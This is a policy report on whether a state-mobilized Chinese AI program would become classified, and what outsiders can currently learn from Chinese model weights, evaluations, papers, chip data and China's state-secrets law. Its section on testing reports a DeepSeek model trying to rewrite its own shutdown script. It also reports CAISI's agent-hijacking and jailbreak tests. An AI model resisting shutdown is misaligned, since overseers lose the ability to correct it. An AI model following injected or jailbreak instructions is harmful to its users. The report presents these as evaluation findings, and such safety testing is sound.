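# Secrecy in a state-run Chinese AI program and what outsiders could no longer see

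## The argument that a Chinese crash program would go dark

China has no publicly known mobilized AI program, meaning one in which the state directs its leading laboratories, chips and researchers toward a single AI goal. The possibility matters mainly because of an American debate over whether the US government should launch a crash program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses people at every kind of mental work. One objection is that China would respond with its own program and run it in secret. Foreign analysts follow Chinese AI largely through the models, papers and conversations that Chinese developers share freely. If those stopped, other governments would have to plan, and perhaps negotiate, knowing much less about what China could do.

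### Background

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Chinese companies near the frontier include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. The Stanford scholar Graham Webster reports in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) a Silicon Valley consensus that the leading open Chinese models trail the leading American ones by roughly six months.

Many of these companies release open-weight models, which means they publish the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Anyone with enough computing power can download such a model, run it, alter it and test it without asking permission. Most developers hold back the training data, so an open-weight model is less open than a fully open-source one. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private, and customers can use those models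 only through an online service.

Developers often measure compute, the computing power used to train or run models, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. *Two Loops* (Ngor Luong, 2026) uses public data to compare the top models of 2025 by training compute. It puts Grok 4, from the American company xAI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at 1.5 × 10^25, roughly a thirtieth as much. Training on that scale takes chips, buildings and electricity, which are harder to hide than a research paper.

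The whole-nation system is the Chinese practice of concentrating state, academic and company resources on a national technical goal. Project 596, which produced an atomic bomb in 1964, was an early case. The USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter in a congressional commission's annual report, traces the same approach through two later funding programs, the 863 Program of 1986 and the 973 Program of 1997. The arrangement is looser in AI. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, the state builds computing centers, pays for research and sets standards, and expects companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to turn breakthroughs into products.

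Track II dialogues are talks between experts outside government from different countries, such as academics, retired officials and company researchers. Track 1.5 talks also include serving officials. Participants cannot commit their governments to anything, but they can learn how the other side's specialists think about a risk and which of them have influence.

### Where the worry comes from

The best-known official call for an American crash program came on 19 November 2024, in the *2024 Report to Congress* of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC). The first of the report's 32 recommendations is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. Congress created the USCC in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China, and does not have to follow its advice.

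The USCC attached two specific measures to its recommendation. Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and the money to pay for them. The secretary of defense would also give items in the AI supply chain a "DX rating", the top class in a federal system for putting government orders ahead of a supplier's other orders. The USCC did not ask for secrecy in the recommendation, although the comparison to the Manhattan Project, a secret wartime effort, suggests it. It also did not mention how China might respond.

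A month later Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, and Gideon Futerman, of Oxford, published a critique of the whole idea. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, write about artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that vastly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. They accept, for the sake of argument, the two assumptions behind the case for racing: that ASI would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed, rational and concerned above all with survival. They then argue that the same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous:

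- A rival would see the project as a threat to its nuclear deterrent, and might attack data centers and chip plants before the project finished.
- Only very fast progress would yield a decisive advantage, and very fast progress leaves the least time to work out how to control the system.
- Whoever controlled the system would hold overwhelming power at home as well as abroad, which is hard to square with liberal democracy.

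The concern about war has persisted. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which draws on their work, claims that an AI race would make a Taiwan Strait crisis more likely to escalate into war.

Katzke and Futerman discuss secrecy several times, but they never predict that China would respond to a US project by classifying its own AI work. They doubt that the United States could avoid provoking an attack by hiding its project, because a rival could monitor energy use, construction, supply chains and the activity of researchers, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. They argue that espionage is a problem for the United States either way, since a rival that steals successfully keeps pace and one that fails has more reason to attack. They also object that a US government racing to build ASI would do so in secret and without public input. The Chinese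 reactions they discuss are military intervention, theft and an attempt to win the race.

Their discussion of treaties counts against the going-dark argument. They write that an ASI project would be "incredibly difficult to reliably keep secret" because it would need data centers so large that satellites could see them under construction. They also model the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers restraint if the other holds back and prefers racing if the other races. From this they conclude that inspection could support an agreement even if it were far from perfect.

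In the paper's illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and mutual racing is worth 1. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table matches the paper's description only if the second player's payoff comes first in each cell.) Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Restraint is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so restraint is the better choice whenever *p* exceeds 1/9, about 11 percent. The exact threshold means little because the payoffs are invented. The general result is that the worse a race would be for everyone, the less confidence a state needs in its rival before restraint makes sense. A critic can accept this and still worry that a sufficiently opaque China would leave Washington without even that much confidence.

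Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that an ASI project would no longer stand out, and would be harder to control, if developers learned to spread a training run over many smaller sites or found algorithms that needed much less compute.

### The five premises

The going-dark argument combines a provocation, which the USCC's proposal would supply, with the competitive logic that Katzke and Futerman describe. It then adds a claim about Chinese secrecy that neither text contains. Set out in full, it has five premises:

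1. China mobilizes. The state directs the leading laboratories, chips and researchers toward one AI goal, whether in answer to a US program or for reasons of its own.
2. The state classifies the mobilized work. It moves the work into classified channels: institutions, contracts and networks in which the work is legally a state secret and the staff have passed vetting.
3. Classification ends open-weight releases, scientific publication and unofficial contact with foreigners.
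4. Without those sources, Western estimates of Chinese capability become less certain, and planners prepare for the worst plausible case instead of the likeliest one.
5. The same opacity makes it hard to verify that China is keeping an agreement on AI.

The argument assumes mobilization and concerns what would follow, so someone who thinks mobilization unlikely can still ask whether the rest of the argument is sound.

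### Whether such a program exists

Public accounts up to August 2026 describe broad state support for AI and a crash effort in semiconductors, but no Chinese program of the kind in premise 1. Analysts disagree about how much Beijing cares about AGI.

Kyle Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI to improve manufacturing, health care, public services and much else, and that AGI is not their goal. Chan does describe one Chinese effort as "Manhattan Project-like", the drive for a self-sufficient chip supply chain. The spending figures in his testimony are not evidence of a crash program for AGI either. Alibaba planned to invest just over $53 billion in AI across three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

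Competition inside China is another reason for doubt. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) describes an industry driven as much by market rivalry as by state direction. Companies poach each other's researchers and cut prices until nobody earns a margin. More than thirty provincial governments back rival companies, and Anhui province's AI plan gives regional competition, not national security, as the reason for its investments. Beijing has the legal power to compel companies, as Lin acknowledges, but it would still have to override many local and commercial interests to pull the best people and chips into one program.

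The Jamestown Foundation takes the contrary view, that the Party-state now regards general intelligence as both attainable and necessary. Official language gives this some support. Zilan Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* notes that the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 calls for exploring paths to AGI and treats it as separate from general-purpose large models. A professor who works on AGI also briefed the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, in April 2025. Qian nonetheless finds a bottom-up movement of scientists and companies that is slowly gaining influence in Beijing, and explicitly says it is not "a secretive Manhattan Project". Even in the Jamestown Foundation's account, companies still do much of the work, which falls short of the state directing them toward a single goal.

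Official vocabulary is weak evidence for or against a crash program. Qian points to the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory. In September 2025, the institute described a system that feeds records of its own tool use back into training. The system also found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. American researchers would call this a step toward self-improving AI, but the institute presented it in the language of the state's AI adoption plan. A government could likewise mobilize without announcing a race to AGI.

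The lack of public evidence also needs careful interpretation, since a successful secret program would leave little of it. Katzke and Futerman argue that a very large project would be visible from outside. If they are right, the lack of evidence is fairly reassuring about a project on that scale, but much less so about a small one.

### Where the argument can break

Each premise after mobilization can fail even if the ones before it hold. State direction does not always bring secrecy. The USCC credits the Tianhe-1A, for a time the world's fastest computer, to scientists and entrepreneurs who drew on state programs such as 863 and 973. China had every reason to publicize that achievement. The Shanghai Innovation Institute has state backing but still published its results. Outsiders can also still learn about the chip effort, the closest thing China now has to a mobilized program. Chan cites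 market research estimating that domestic chips made up nearly 41 percent of China's AI chip sales in 2025, and press reports of a prototype lithography machine in a Shenzhen laboratory.

The state could classify its largest training runs and still let companies release other models, which win customers and goodwill abroad. Companies can also become less open without a state mobilization. In 2026, Alibaba withheld the weights of its most powerful Qwen 3.6 model. Webster thinks it most likely did so for business reasons, and the company reversed the policy with Qwen 3.8.

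The last two premises are also separable. Analysts could become less certain about China without military planners assuming the worst. A country whose laboratories publish nothing could still accept inspectors under a treaty, who would see things that published papers don't contain.

How much outsiders could still see would therefore depend on whether secrecy was total or partial. Under total secrecy, Chinese developers would release nothing and meet no foreigners. Under partial secrecy, foreigners could still test Chinese models and talk to Chinese researchers, but the best work would be done in secret. The public models would then set a lower bound on Chinese capability, which analysts might mistake for its full extent.

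Outsiders learn about a foreign program in two ways. One is voluntary disclosure, when a developer or state chooses to release information such as weights, papers and conference talks. The other is independent observation, when others gather information without the developer's consent through satellite images, trade records or espionage. Classification can stop voluntary disclosure but can only hinder independent observation, which Katzke and Futerman mostly rely on when they say an ASI project would be hard to hide.

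Satellite images and trade records cannot fully replace what Chinese companies publish. They can help an analyst estimate how many chips a site holds and how much power it draws, but they give much less indication of how well its engineers use those chips, which matters a great deal in China's case. Chan describes Chinese laboratories that make up for scarce compute with more efficient designs. These include models that activate only some of their parameters for each piece of text, methods that reduce the computation needed to relate the parts of a text to one another, and less precise number formats that shrink a model with little loss of quality. Outsiders know about such methods largely because Chinese companies publish technical reports alongside their models' weights.

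## What outsiders can see of Chinese AI today

Outsiders learn more about Chinese AI from downloadable model weights than from any other public source. Companies choose whether to publish the weights, but they can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

### Testing a model from its weights

Having the weights gives a tester several advantages over a customer of an online service:

- The tester can leave out the provider's filters, the extra software that blocks some questions and answers. Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that works on AI safety, tested whether a DeepSeek model would try to rewrite its own shutdown script. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), it did so at a rate of 40 percent without the provider's guardrails and 12 percent with the filters on.
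- The test questions stay private. An online provider can log what customers type and could train its next model on it.
- The tester can retrain the model, for example to stop it refusing dangerous requests, and so find out what a determined user could get from it.
- The tester can record the numbers that pass through the model as it works, and look for behavior that only certain inputs trigger.
- The file never changes, so another laboratory can repeat the test a year later.

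Nobody can tell from a model's weights what data it was trained on, how many chips were used, which experiments failed, or what other models the laboratory has trained. Testers can also miss things in the model they have. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that the behavior and security of Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

### The US government's tests

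The most detailed official tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China.

CAISI published its first results on DeepSeek in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes CAISI's tests of three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI also tried to divert AI agents from their users' tasks with malicious instructions, and agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on the American models. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique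 to get around the models' refusals, the same DeepSeek model responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented these results as evidence that "American AI dominates", so CAISI's parent department had a political use for them. Because the weights are open, anyone who doubts the scores can rerun the public benchmarks, which offers some protection against bias.

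In November 2025 CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model scored 93.1 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 91.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5. On the hacking benchmark Cybench it scored 40 percent, compared with 73.5 percent for GPT-5. CAISI also asked it politically sensitive questions in four languages. It agreed with about 26 percent of Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7 percent when asked in English, so a tester who used only English would have missed most of the censorship.

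CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI itself ran the model on Nvidia chips in the cloud, using DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its own setup. It committed in advance to nine benchmarks in five fields so that it could not choose tests by their results. Two of the nine used questions that CAISI believed were not in the models' training data.

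V4 Pro came close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on science and mathematics questions and fell far behind on hacking, abstract puzzles and one of the two software tests:

| Benchmark | What it tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 99% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in software | 74% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 79% |
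| PortBench (non-public) | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% | 71% |

CAISI turned these scores into one number with a method from exam design called item response theory. The method treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as a question with difficulty δ. It then looks for the values that best fit all the results, on the assumption that the chance of success is

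p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI reports ability on a scale where every 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 13 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

The lag in months is the gap between the release dates of models with similar performance. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's technical report used different benchmarks, on which V4 Pro matched American models only two months old, so an analyst who relied on that report would have estimated a lag of two months.

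Other estimates vary widely. Webster's Silicon Valley consensus was a lag of roughly six months. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put it at 3 to 12 months in a report that appears in Chinese in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026). The newest figure is shorter, at 93 days. That is how long Kimi K3.1 Pro took to reach a level first associated with a closed American model, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), though on a separate index it still trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points. Even when analysts have the weights, their estimates can differ by most of a year, partly because they choose different tests and different American models for comparison.

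### Testing a model through an online service

Companies also disclose voluntarily when they offer a model through an online service, but this gives outsiders less. Users can see the model's answers to their questions but not its internal workings. The company can also change the model without notice or close a user's account.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested the hacking skills of Moonshot's Kimi K3 within a week of its launch on 16 July 2026, before Moonshot had published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the agencies ran only a selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Their overall score for K3 therefore comes from a single benchmark and has a wider margin of error than the scores of other models.

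That benchmark, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks, each based on a real flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The tasks measure how far a model gets, from reproducing a crash to running code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome. K3 scored 32 percent. GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model for hacking, scored 24 percent. The leading American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). K3 never ran code of the attacker's choice, while the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

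In the second test, the model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert around 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once someone had given it a way in.

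The agencies switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so refusals probably do not explain its low scores. The agencies did not estimate how many months K3 trails the American models. Three days before they published, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) quoted analysts who thought K3 could narrow the gap to weeks. That estimate looks wrong for hacking, although *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that a separate UK AISI analysis found the gap between open and closed models in this field had shrunk during 2026. Moonshot later released K3's weights under a custom license, according to *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* (TechInformed).

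### Technical papers

Companies describe their methods in papers and blog posts, a third kind of voluntary disclosure. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* gives the model's size, 2.8 trillion parameters, and names two of the design ideas behind it. Outsiders can check the size once they have the weights. They cannot check the amount of training data in the same way, and they need it to estimate compute. A common rule of thumb is

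training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters that the model uses for each piece of text and D is the number of pieces of text, or tokens, in its training data. If companies stopped publishing D, analysts would have to guess it.

Papers also leave out whatever the company would rather not discuss. DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks for V4 Pro is a mild example.

### Company accounts and military purchases

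A company listed on a stock exchange has to publish accounts, name its main shareholders and warn investors about risks. Analysts can therefore follow Alibaba's spending, but its accounts don't show how much goes into training frontier models or how good those models are. This source also depends on consent, because companies choose whether to list. DeepSeek may soon become easier to study. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, reported that in July it was preparing to sell shares to the public and might file before the end of the year. One of its investors is a state fund for the AI industry.

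Military procurement notices are a more direct sign of state use. Chinese military units and defense companies publish some of their tenders and contract awards, which show who bought what from whom. The notices are voluntary disclosures by the state, since the buyer decides whether to publish, and the AI developer may have no say. They omit secret purchases and free software, such as open-weight models, which a unit can download without a contract with the developer.

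Test scores cannot show whether an army uses a model. According to the think tank report on Huxiu, leading Chinese models can already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but their power needs and delays have kept the military from deploying them widely. The House Homeland Security Committee devoted one annex of its report to Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and the cyber branch of the Chinese military. It put other material in a classified annex, so Congress already has information that the public does not.

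### Chips, power and buildings

Outsiders can track chip sales, satellite images and power data mostly through independent observation. Analysts can count legal chip sales from company revenues, customs records and market research, but smuggling makes those counts too low. ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a repost of a Fortune commentary, says Chinese companies and the Chinese military now have $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified that the company had broken no trade laws. At an assumed $40,000 a chip, $10 billion would buy 250,000 of them, enough to make any national total based on legal sales unreliable. Publicly known smuggling cases also give only a minimum, because successful smugglers aren't prosecuted. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China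 AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls preventing large-scale chip smuggling "exceedingly difficult".

An analyst can measure a data center's buildings, cooling equipment and electrical substation from satellite images and use them to estimate its power supply. An Nvidia H100 chip draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling. A site with 20,000 of them would need about 28 megawatts, which is common for commercial data centers, so it would not stand out. A site with 200,000 would need about 280 megawatts and be much easier to notice.

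The next step, from chips to training compute, requires information that no image contains:

compute = number of chips × top speed of each × share of that speed achieved × seconds

If engineers achieve 40 percent of the top speed of 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, they can train a model with about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. That is four times Luong's estimate for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. At 20 percent, they get half as much. An analyst would also have to know that the chips spent those 90 days training a model and not answering customers' questions.

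National power statistics are even less specific. *In the AI race with the US* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a vast expansion of China's electricity supply that could help it close the AI gap. The expansion is good evidence that China could power a very large AI program, but outsiders can't tell from it whether one exists, because the same grid supplies everything else.

### The dispute over DeepSeek's costs and chips

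DeepSeek is probably the most closely studied AI company in China, and outsiders still cannot agree on how many chips it has.

The argument began with the cost of DeepSeek's V3 model. According to Gregory Allen's testimony to Congress, the company multiplied 2.788 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time by an assumed $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. Allen points out that this covers only the final, successful training run and omits the hundreds of experiments before it. The newsletter crossingriver, in *DeepSeek's Reported US$7–10 Billion Funding Round*, gives an even smaller figure for R1, $294,000, plus roughly $6 million for the base model it was built on.

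The figure for the final run is believable. DeepSeek's V3 paper reports 37 billion parameters in use for each token and 14.8 trillion tokens of training data, so the rule of thumb gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Spread over 2.788 million chip-hours, that is about a third of an H800's rated speed at the usual precision, which is ordinary for a large training run. But outsiders can't work out from the total how many chips DeepSeek owned, because a cluster of 2,000 could do the work in 58 days and one of 20,000 could do it in six.

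DeepSeek had publicly acknowledged having 10,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, written when the company still had a low profile, gives chip analyst Dylan Patel's best guess that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 chips from the newer Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H800.

A third figure emerged in July 2026, when minutes of a May meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors leaked online. Citing the minutes, Zhang reports in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* that DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Hopper-type chips and had received most of them in the previous two months. If that is right, DeepSeek had far fewer than 50,000 when Patel made the guess. Public evidence doesn't show why the figures differ. Patel may have counted chips that belonged to High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns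 DeepSeek, or guessed too high, or Liang may have left something out.

DeepSeek has not confirmed the minutes, and Fan and Li wrote that Bloomberg had not verified them. But *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (Li and Wen, 2026) reports that an institution that invested in DeepSeek said the meeting took place and the contents were genuine. The text came from speech recognition software, and Huxiu's *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026) warns that names and numbers may contain errors, so the general picture is more trustworthy than any single figure.

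Sales records can mislead because they omit chips that weren't bought legally. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Huawei allotted DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, and the minutes record Liang as saying that larger internet companies needed Huawei's chips more because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips".

A figure of 5 percent for Chinese compute also comes from the minutes, but it describes only DeepSeek. According to Zhang, Liang claimed that DeepSeek had achieved comparable results with about one-twentieth of the computing power of leading American AI companies, while trailing them by 12 to 18 months. DeepSeek's figures are easy to mistake for China's. A summary line on Huxiu's page gives 20,000 chips as the total for all of China, which cannot be right if Huawei alone sold 16,000 to DeepSeek and more to bigger customers.

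Estimates for the country are much higher. Wu Hequan, of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, said in September that China had 21 percent of the world's computing capacity and the United States 46 percent, according to *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. These estimates don't show how much of the national total the state could gather for one training run, which is what matters for a mobilized program.

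### Why a released model shows only a minimum

Laboratories in every country spend time testing a model and preparing the service between training and release, so even an open company will usually have something newer in-house. Some models may never come out because they cost too much to run. In The Low Down's translation, *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, an investor says this of the largest American models. Liang told the investors that DeepSeek builds its models first to help its own researchers develop the next version faster. Such a model is valuable to a laboratory even if nobody outside ever uses it.

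Liang also said that DeepSeek would not release a weaker model while keeping a stronger one for itself, according to iFeng's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026). But under the policy DeepSeek published in December 2026, the company now approves online service and the release of weights separately, and will compare each candidate with the strongest models already available, according to ChinaTechNews. DeepSeek could therefore offer its best model online for some time before releasing the weights, or never release them.

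Test scores can also be too high. A model that saw the questions in training will score better than it should, so CAISI's uncontaminated tests matter. The House Homeland Security Committee says that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, even accurate scores overstate what Chinese laboratories could do without American models to learn from.

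American laboratories hold models back too, so the measured lag could be wrong in either direction. Let L be the lag in months between released models, and suppose that American laboratories keep their best work in-house for h(US) months and Chinese ones for h(CN). If both sides advance steadily, then

lag between in-house models = L + h(US) − h(CN)

With CAISI's figure of eight months for L, the real lag is ten months if American companies wait three months and Chinese companies wait one, but two months if American companies wait one month and Chinese companies wait seven. Outsiders can measure L, but they know little about h(CN) beyond what Chinese companies choose to tell them.

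### Which sources need the developer's consent

| Source | Kind | Developer's consent? | Main thing it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | Voluntary disclosure | Yes, once | Models still in-house |
| Online service | Voluntary disclosure | Yes, for as long as it runs | The model's inner workings |
| Technical papers | Voluntary disclosure | Yes | Failed experiments, unflattering results |
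| Stock-exchange filings | Voluntary disclosure | Yes, through the decision to list | What the models can do |
| Military procurement notices | Voluntary disclosure by the state | No, but the buyer's | Secret purchases, free downloads |
| Chip sales and smuggling cases | Independent observation | No | Undetected smuggling, who uses the chips |
| Satellite images and power data | Mostly independent observation | No, though the state publishes power statistics | What the chips are doing, and how well |
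| Leaked minutes | Independent observation | No | Confirmation that they are accurate |

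## How Chinese AI work would become classified

Most of what outsiders know about Chinese AI is information that developers agree to share, which they could no longer do if their work were a state secret. China would not need new legislation to classify AI work, because officials can already classify scientific work and private companies already carry out classified military contracts. It is much less certain how much frontier AI officials would choose to classify.

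### Who can create a state secret

Under the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), a state secret is a matter that bears on national security and interests, that officials have identified through a legal procedure, and that only a limited group may know for a set period. Science and technology is one of the fields the law lists, along with defense, diplomacy and the economy. There are three levels:

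| Level | Harm from a leak | Usual maximum term | Who may assign it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top secret | Extremely serious | 30 years | Central and provincial bodies, and organizations they authorize |
| Secret | Serious | 20 years | The same, plus city-level bodies and organizations they authorize |
| Confidential | Some harm | 10 years | The same as for "secret" |

The National Administration of State Secrets Protection's classification rules (2025) set out the procedure:

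1. The administration, alone or with the ministry in charge of a field, draws up a catalogue of what counts as secret in that field. The Central Military Commission does this for military matters.
2. The employee responsible for a listed item proposes a level, a term and a list of people who may know about it.
3. The head of the organization, or someone the head has appointed, approves the proposal in writing.
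4. An organization that lacks the authority to classify must protect the item at once and ask a superior body, the responsible ministry or the secrecy authorities to decide.

A catalogue can itself be a state secret, so foreigners might never learn that officials had added frontier AI training to one.

Under China's 2015 science and technology secrecy rules, technology can be classified if its disclosure could weaken defense or public security, reduce the country's international competitiveness in science and technology, hold back long-term development, or damage its reputation, interests or foreign relations. A much cheaper way to train a frontier model could qualify on competitiveness grounds even if it had no military use.

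The same rules forbid officials to classify technology that is already public in China or abroad, or whose spread they cannot effectively control. Officials could not lawfully make weights a state secret after people had downloaded them, so they would have to act before a release. The 2025 rules also exclude trade secrets, but this is a weaker barrier because a ministry could commission new work from a company and classify that. An organization that disputes a classification must object first to the body that made the decision and then to the secrecy authorities, so none of these limits gives a company much protection.

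### What the 2024 revision added

NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) prints the law's 2010 and 2024 versions side by side. Science and technology appears in both, so the power to classify AI research is older than the current race. Several of the changes would still matter to an AI program:

- The revised law places secrecy work explicitly under the leadership of the Communist Party.
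- The national or provincial secrecy authorities can give an organization the power to classify in special circumstances, when it cannot get that power through the normal route.
- Organizations must guard against data that become a state secret only when someone combines them. This could apply to a large training dataset built from harmless parts.
- People who leave secret work go through a cooling-off period. The old law restricted the jobs they could take during it, and the new one also restricts travel abroad.
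- Organizations must protect "work secrets", which are matters that fall short of a state secret but would have some adverse effect if they leaked.

Commentators disagree about the provision on work secrets. The law firm WilmerHale warns in *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) that the term is unclear and that officials could interpret it broadly, which would encourage self-censorship. Geotechnopolit argues in *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* that the provision mainly binds government bodies and resembles the American category of "controlled unclassified information".

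The text of the law better supports Geotechnopolit's position on ordinary companies. The duty falls on state bodies and on organizations that handle state secrets, and a company that sells chatbots to the public is normally neither. But an AI company that accepted a classified contract would become an organization that handles state secrets, and it might then also have to protect unclassified information from its government work, such as budgets, schedules or the names of partner institutes.

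### How a private company becomes a cleared supplier

Under the State Council's implementing regulations (2024), a company can take on classified work only if it has existed in China for at least a year, has no criminal record and has had no leak in the past year. It also needs secure premises and equipment, and an office or person in charge of secrecy. Its staff on the classified work must be Chinese nationals unless the state makes an exception.

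A company also needs a secrecy qualification to research or produce weapons, or to build classified computer networks or secret military facilities. The secrecy authorities grant it after reviewing the company, sometimes jointly with other departments. The company must then inspect itself every year and may not pass the classified work to an unqualified subcontractor. For most other classified work, the client checks the supplier's competence and secrecy management itself. A ministry could therefore commission a secret general-purpose model from a company without the qualification, but the military could not hire such a company for weapons research. Revised rules on military equipment research, which also cover confidentiality, took effect in March 2025, according to Xinhua's *Xi signs order to promulgate revised regulations on military equipment research* (2025).

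The company then has to vet staff who will have access to secrets. Chinese law sorts them into core, important and general grades, and all of them must pass a review and sign a secrecy pledge. Under Nanchang Hangkong University's vetting rules (2018), for example, reviewers examine a candidate's political stance, conduct, education, main social connections and contacts abroad. Anyone who holds foreign citizenship, or permanent or long-term residence in another country, fails. A company's rules might differ, but a similar test would exclude some researchers who had built careers overseas.

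Many private companies already sell AI to the Chinese military. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the military published in 2023 and 2024. The awards went to 1,560 organizations, of which 338 won at least two contracts. Eleven of the top fifteen were state-owned companies or defense research institutes, but close to three-quarters of the 338 had no declared state ownership. The data exclude secret contracts, so they are weak evidence of who wins the most sensitive work.

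The military can use a model even if its developer has no clearance. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* finds that private companies are the leading suppliers of DeepSeek-based tools to the military. These suppliers can work from the published weights, so the military's use of a Chinese model can be secret even when the model is developed publicly.

### What would change at DeepSeek

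Suppose a ministry hired DeepSeek to train a new model and classified the project from the start. DeepSeek is old enough to qualify for the work, so it would first choose and vet a team. Under the 2015 rules, the ministry would sign a secrecy agreement with the company, the company with the project leader, and the project leader with each researcher. The company could not normally employ foreigners on the project.

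DeepSeek would also need separate computers. The secrecy authorities must test and approve a classified system before anyone uses it, and nobody may connect it to the internet without approved protection, so the company could hardly train the model on the machines that run its public chatbot. It would have to set some chips aside, leaving fewer for its other work when it is already short of them.

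The secrecy could cover the project's goals, its technical route, and its key know-how and parameters. Researchers would need a secrecy review before publishing a paper, applying for a patent or speaking at a conference. They would also have to report planned contacts with foreign colleagues and get permission to go abroad. Because this secrecy can damage a scientist's career, the 2015 rules forbid employers to hold a lack of publications against staff on secret projects when deciding on prizes and promotions.

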